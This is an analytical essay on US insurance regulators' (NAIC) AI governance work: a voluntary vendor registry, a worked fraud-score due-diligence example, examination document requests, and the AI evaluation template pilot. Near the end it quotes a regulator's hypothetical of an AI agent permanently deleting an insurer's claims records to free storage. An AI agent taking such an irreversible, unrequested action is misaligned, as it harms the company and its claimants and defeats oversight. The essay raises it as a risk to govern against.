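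At a meeting on February 26, Kristin Abbott of the American Property Casualty Insurance Association warned that vendors with customers outside US insurance might be unwilling or unable to comply. Eric Ellsworth, a consumer advocate, replied that light mandatory registration was much like the forms a vendor fills out for any new client. He also thought it unwise to narrow the scope so early, because poor data bought for marketing could cause serious, unnoticed problems.

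On March 23 the working group agreed to start with pricing and underwriting, because its members thought vendors' models were most common and mattered most there, and states already had experience with vendors' filings. They did not decide whether registration should be voluntary. A voluntary registry could start without new legislation, but several states had found voluntary schemes incomplete, and confidentiality laws might not protect what vendors chose to submit.

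In a 2026 post on Monitaur's site, Habayeb wrote that there was "still a lot of fog around how or if regulators might evaluate vendors directly", and he questioned whether regulators had the capacity to do so. A representative of Verisk, a large supplier of insurance data and models, told the working group that there were probably hundreds of vendors and potentially thousands, which gives some support to his doubt about capacity.

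The next version, the NAIC's *Regulatory Framework for Third-Party Data and Model Vendors* (2026), came out on July 8. It covers only pricing and underwriting in property and casualty insurance, and registration is voluntary. A vendor that registers would describe its governance, list the insurers that bought its products and promise to answer regulators within set deadlines. Each year a senior leader with technical expertise would attest that the governance program worked and that the products complied with the law in each state where insurers used them.

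If a vendor withholds information that a regulator requests, the regulator may prohibit insurers from using the product in that state. Consumer representatives suggested something similar in 2023. A vendor could also file its model directly with the regulator, much as the Insured Retirement Institute had proposed, to avoid revealing all its secrets to its customers. Vendors that register must have governance programs consistent with the model bulletin, a requirement similar to the one that regulators dropped from the contract terms.

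This would help small insurers, because a regulator that can bar a product from a state's market has far more leverage than one small customer. Each insurer would still be responsible for testing whether a model suits its business and for getting access to the information it needs.

The working group took comments until August 5 and discussed them on August 12. The NAIC's *Meeting Summary Report* (2026) lists no vote on the framework at that meeting.

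### An illustration: buying a fraud score

Suppose a small auto insurer wants to buy a score from 0 to 100 that estimates how likely a claim is to be fraudulent. The vendor suggests sending every claim above 80 to an investigator. The company and numbers are invented.

**Risk rating.** The insurer rates the score as high-risk because it supports a decision about paying claims, and a false alarm could leave an honest customer waiting for money to repair a car. An investigator makes the final decision but may come to trust the score too much. The insurer also depends on the vendor for the whole system, and it can't fully explain a result to the customer because the vendor won't disclose its formula.

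**Due diligence.** The insurer asks what data the vendor used, how it tested the score and where the score performs badly. It then runs the score on 2,000 of its own closed claims. One hundred claims score above 80, and investigators had confirmed fraud in 25 of them. The other 75 customers would have faced an investigation with no fraud found, so the insurer needs to work out whether a higher cutoff would be fairer and whether it can investigate quickly enough to meet the state's claims rules.

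In the contract, the insurer asks for the right to audit the vendor and for help with regulators' inquiries, as in the bulletin. It also asks for notice before the vendor changes the model, because a change could make the insurer's own test out of date. The bulletin doesn't mention this notice.

If the vendor refuses an audit, the insurer first asks for a report from an independent auditor, which the bulletin accepts as an alternative. If the vendor refuses that too, the insurer can use methods from the 2011 banking guidance. It can change only the ZIP code on some test claims and check whether the scores change. If a claim's score rises from 60 to 85, location has a large effect and could be a proxy for race. The insurer can also compare the claims the vendor's system flags with those its own investigators would have flagged.

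Depending on the test results, the insurer might use the score only to decide which files an investigator reads first, and require separate evidence before anyone delays or denies a payment. It would keep its old referral rules ready in case it had to drop the vendor. If the tests left serious doubt about whether the score was lawful, the insurer should not buy it. The missing audit clause might be excusable under the bulletin, but an unfair denial would still be the insurer's violation. The proposed registry would not help either, since the working group has left fraud detection for later.

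## Documents, examinations and his advice to insurers

An insurer that tests a vendor's fraud score should keep the results, because an examiner may ask for them long afterwards. Section 4 of the NAIC bulletin lists what a state insurance department may request during an investigation or market conduct examination.

### What examiners may request

The main items are these:

- **The program.** Examiners may ask for the written AIS Program, evidence that the company adopted it, training materials, and an account of any AI the program leaves out.
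- **Proof that staff follow it**, such as records of the committees that oversee AI and of internal monitoring and audits.
- **Inventories** and descriptions of the predictive models and AI systems that could lead to adverse consumer outcomes.
- **Data records**, including lineage (where data came from and what happened to it along the way), quality, suitability and bias analysis.
- **Test results**, including validation and checks for model drift, with the thresholds the insurer used.
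- **Vendor files.** These cover the insurer's due diligence, its contracts, any audits of the vendor, and tests of the vendor's data or models.

The regulators shortened the list after July 2023, dropping planned requests for any decision not to adopt a written program and for documents on the qualifications of key staff. A department can still ask for anything it considers relevant.

In its letter in the NAIC file, the ACLI objected that the vendor items did more than list documents. Regulators had named the terms they expected to see in contracts, which the ACLI read as a hint about what insurers should include. It wanted the item to say only "contracts", but the final text still names terms, including warranties, data security and cooperation with regulators. The ACLI had a point. The regulators also tell insurers to design their documentation "with Section 4 in mind", and a company that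 expects an examiner to ask for vendor audits has a good reason to start ordering them.

Section 4 ends by saying that insurers may show that they comply with the law "through alternative means", including practices that differ from those in the bulletin. For example, a small insurer with one claims model might have no committee minutes or drift reports, but could show that an adjuster rechecked every denial and how often the adjuster overruled the model.

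The regulators say in the same paragraph that they expect insurers to produce these kinds of documents when asked, so the clause doesn't excuse an insurer from answering questions. If an insurer relies on a substitute, the examiner, who may bring in outside specialists, might find it unconvincing.

### The retention standard that the NAIC did not adopt

The regulators don't say how detailed an insurer's records should be or how long it should keep them. The item on the subject reads, in full, "Data and record retention", and it did not change between the July draft and the final text.

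In their 2023 letter, Habayeb and Clark proposed that records be detailed enough for a competent outsider to understand a system's inputs and how it produced its output. Suppose a customer complains about an application rejected 18 months earlier, and the insurer has since updated the model twice. To meet the standard, the insurer would probably need the applicant's data as it stood on the day of the decision, the version of the model used, the score, and a note of anything an underwriter changed. A general report on the model's accuracy would not be enough. The NAIC did not adopt this standard or a related suggestion from Indiana's insurance department that insurers keep the reasons for each material update.

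The standard would work well for an ordinary pricing model. It is harder to meet with a large neural network, where complete records might let an outsider repeat a result without understanding it. Keeping more personal data for longer also exposes more of it to theft, and the regulators want insurers to protect that data. A workable standard would need to limit how long insurers keep it.

Later evidence makes the proposal look more useful than it may have in 2023. Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, an agency that rates insurers' financial strength, spoke to regulators in August 2026, according to NAIC minutes. He said a company using generative AI should know what prompts went into it, and a company using AI agents should log their actions so it can reconstruct what happened. When he asked insurers about governance, they most often answered that a human was in the loop. They mostly told him this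 in conversation, and he had seen little written documentation. AM Best has no formal process for collecting such information, so this is one analyst's impression.

Monitaur would gain from a stricter rule, but that doesn't make the proposal wrong. An examiner can't check a decision that nobody can reconstruct.

### The 2025 webinar: one structure for many states

By February 2025, when Habayeb was advising insurers on the bulletin, many states had issued it and some large ones had replaced it with their own rules. In the webinar that AAIS hosted, he recommended that insurers use a consistent, repeatable structure for managing AI in every state. He said an insurer should know that AI is in use, be able to prove that it evaluated whether the use was appropriate, and keep "an eye on it". He suggested concentrating on the highest-risk uses in 2025, and said robust testing and continuous monitoring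 might take somewhat longer.

A single structure makes sense because an insurer can use the same evidence to answer questions in several states. If it has documented how it tested an underwriting model, it doesn't need to test the model again for each insurance department. But it would still have to check the structure against binding rules such as Colorado's.

Starting with the riskiest systems fits the bulletin's instruction to match controls to potential harm, but the timing is Habayeb's own judgment. The regulators set no phase-in period, and an examiner can ask about any system from the day a state issues the bulletin. An insurer that follows his advice should probably record why it left some systems for later.

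He also praised the structure of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, though he noted it was still evolving. He urged insurers to align AI governance with existing industry standards, such as actuarial practices. The bulletin mentions the NIST framework but not actuarial standards. However, insurers' actuaries already follow those standards, so extending them to AI may be easier than starting again.

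Mary Block, the Vermont regulator, put more weight on people, and wanted insurers to assemble the right team first and then write policies that set out roles and responsibilities. Habayeb added that an insurer should be ready to explain how each system connects to those policies: "How have you affected that policy?" Section 4 similarly lets an examiner looking at a particular model request proof that the insurer followed its own program in building and using it. For example, if the policy calls for an independent test before launch, the insurer needs to be able to produce the test.

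### The AI Systems Evaluation Tool

The bulletin's list is long and general, so two examiners could question the same insurer quite differently. The NAIC's AI Systems Evaluation Tool is a template of questions meant to make these inquiries more alike. It is not a certification, a rating system or a new law. Regulators later renamed it the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement to reduce confusion about its purpose, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance*.

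The template has four exhibits. In version 5.0, which the NAIC presented on August 31, 2026, they cover the following:

| Exhibit | Subject | Examples of what regulators request |
|---|---|---|
| A | How much AI the insurer uses, and where | Number of systems in each business area; models that affect consumers or finances; a model inventory |
| B | The AIS Program, as a narrative or a checklist | Reporting to the board; independence of testing; tracking of consumer complaints |
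| C | Each high-risk model | Version, vendor, limitations, date of last test, any regulatory action over its use |
| D | Data used in the models | Use and source of 24 listed kinds of data, such as aerial images, education level and voice analysis |

Regulators can start with Exhibit A and stop there if the insurer uses little AI or its systems carry low risk. They can also cut questions that don't matter to a narrower examination. Every exhibit comes with an instruction to tailor it in this way.

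### The pilot and its results

Starting in March 2026, twelve states tried out the template: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. They selected insurers by factors such as market share, lines of business and expected reliance on AI, according to Alston Privacy. Bressler's *Technological advancements are top of mind at the NAIC* (2026) adds that they generally approached domestic insurers, meaning those based in their own state.

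Nathan Houdek, the Wisconsin commissioner who chairs the working group, described the trial in August. Some states had used the questions in examinations they had already planned, and others had sent them as a separate questionnaire. The states had met almost weekly. Nicole Crockett of Florida called the process effective, but she credited the states' collaboration and gave no figures on what they had learned about insurers.

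The pilot's clearest results are the changes made between versions 4.0 and 5.0. Regulators defined "direct consumer impact" and "AI model", and explained how an insurer should decide whether a financial effect is material. They made several implied requests explicit, most notably the request for a model inventory. They also added questions about how insurers make models explainable and oversee vendors' models. These changes suggest that insurers had trouble understanding some questions, which is a useful finding, but they don't show whether the answers helped anyone find a harmful system.

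Version 5.0 also treats generalized linear models (GLMs), a standard statistical technique in insurance pricing, as machine learning and counts them separately from generative AI and other models. A simple GLM might multiply a base premium of $600 by 1.5 for a young driver and by 0.9 for low mileage to get $810. Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning* reported the broader scope.

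The pilot was due to run through September, though the working group expected some states to finish later. Regulators planned to take comments on version 5.0 for 30 days and on version 6.0 for 14, then consider version 7.0 for adoption at the NAIC's fall meeting. The NAIC's *2026 Fall National Meeting* (2026) lists that meeting for November 14 to 17 in Dallas. These documents describe the plan for a vote but not its outcome.

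### Objections from insurers

Trade groups had opposed parts of the pilot before it began, in a joint letter of December 5, 2025 that Hilton described in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*. They complained that participation would be mandatory, that the pilot had no fixed duration, and that it could lead to penalties. They also objected to regulators using the template in both financial and market conduct examinations. Two days later the working group went through the draft in an extended session and edited it on screen, according to the NAIC (2025).

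InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC group nearly set to kick off pilot test* reported that regulators responded on scope by saying they didn't have to use the template. That does little to reassure an insurer whose regulator does use it. Version 5.0 explains more fully that the NAIC's existing examination handbooks still govern which companies regulators question, and that the questions about an insurer's program do not create new requirements for it.

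Duplication is a concern for any insurer that operates in several states. Under version 5.0, a company can point to an answer it has already given to any state's department, and regulators "may accept" it if it is still current, but they don't have to. An earlier answer also may not fit if the second state has changed the question.

Regulators promise to keep responses confidential under the requesting state's law, and they tell examiners to cite the statutes that apply. This is reasonable, but how well the responses are protected depends on the state and the legal authority it uses to request them. Insurers that received the questions outside a regular examination had the most reason to check what protection applied.

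### Habayeb's view of the template

Habayeb was more welcoming of the template than the trade groups were. In his 2026 post for Monitaur, he wrote that a common pattern for questions and examinations would be "a huge win for the industry", because the lack of a shared language for AI governance causes confusion. He thought most of the template was good business.

Habayeb's main worry was Exhibit D, where he saw a "slippery slope between more generalized data governance and an AI-centric evaluation". He feared that insurers and regulators might do a lot of work on data for no clear benefit. Others in the industry shared this concern, and one comment letter in the NAIC file on version 2.0 asked regulators to delete the exhibit as overly burdensome.

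Habayeb described Exhibit D as calling for lineage, quality checks and exhaustive documentation. Version 5.0 requires less. For each kind of data, an insurer explains how the model uses it and whether it came from inside the company or from a vendor. Regulators removed a column that required insurers to name the relevant models again for every kind of data, and they suggested leaving out data that doesn't matter to a given line of insurance. But they also mentioned that an examiner might ask for a data dictionary, a document that defines every field in a dataset, which could be very long for a large insurer.

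Even so, deleting Exhibit D would be a mistake. Education level or neighborhood demographics could stand in for race in a pricing model, and a regulator who doesn't know the model uses them can't ask about it. The exhibit would be most useful if examiners used it only for models they already had reason to question. Removing it wouldn't end requests about data lineage and quality, because the bulletin lists both.

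Habayeb also warned that states could alter the questions, so compliance might differ slightly from state to state. Houdek confirmed in August that each state could modify or add to them. This warning is in tension with the complaint about Exhibit D. When a state drops questions that don't apply, it saves insurers work but makes the template less uniform, and uniformity was what Habayeb liked most about it.

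### His three steps for insurers

The post ends with three pieces of advice, which rest on the bulletin to different degrees.

Habayeb advises insurers to follow the working group. The bulletin doesn't require this, but it takes little effort and the questions have changed several times. He also tells insurers to ask themselves whether they have a written program and whether the board is involved. The bulletin calls for a written program but not a board vote.

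Habayeb advises insurers to inventory everything, including AI that isn't generative. The text strongly supports this advice. Regulators expect an inventory of predictive models, a category that includes many older pricing tools. They may also ask which AI systems the program leaves out, and an insurer can't answer that without a list that covers more than the program. The attention to GLMs in version 5.0 makes the advice look even better. An existing inventory can also save work, because an insurer may offer it in place of Exhibit A.

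Habayeb also advises insurers to treat financial risk as high-risk. This goes beyond the bulletin, in which regulators define potential harm in terms of consumers. The advice comes from the template, in which regulators also ask about models used for investments, reinsurance and reserves (the money an insurer sets aside for future claims). A reserving model that underestimates claims may not harm any customer today, but it could leave the company short of money to pay claims later. In August, Gennady Stolyarov, a Nevada regulator, said that staff can correct the damage when a chatbot gives a customer wrong information, but that a company might not recover if an AI agent permanently deleted its claims records to free up storage. An insurer that rated its systems only by their effect on consumers could miss the danger from the agent.

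Habayeb's commercial interest is clearest in his advice to inventory AI systems, since a longer list is harder to manage without software. But Mondaq's *What to do if you receive a NAIC AI systems evaluation tool*, a legal guide with no governance software to sell, also tells insurers to inventory their AI. It also advises them to treat a pilot request as an examination inquiry and to protect trade secrets and confidentiality. Habayeb's post gives no advice on confidentiality, an important omission for an insurer about to hand over details of its pricing models.

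Of Habayeb's advice to insurers, buying a product has the weakest support. Neither the bulletin nor the template requires special software, and an insurer with a few models could keep its inventory in a spreadsheet. Habayeb writes that Monitaur can help manage high-risk details "exactly to the NAIC's specs". Those specifications changed during the pilot, and any state can change them again, so a buyer would want to know how quickly the product will reflect changes.
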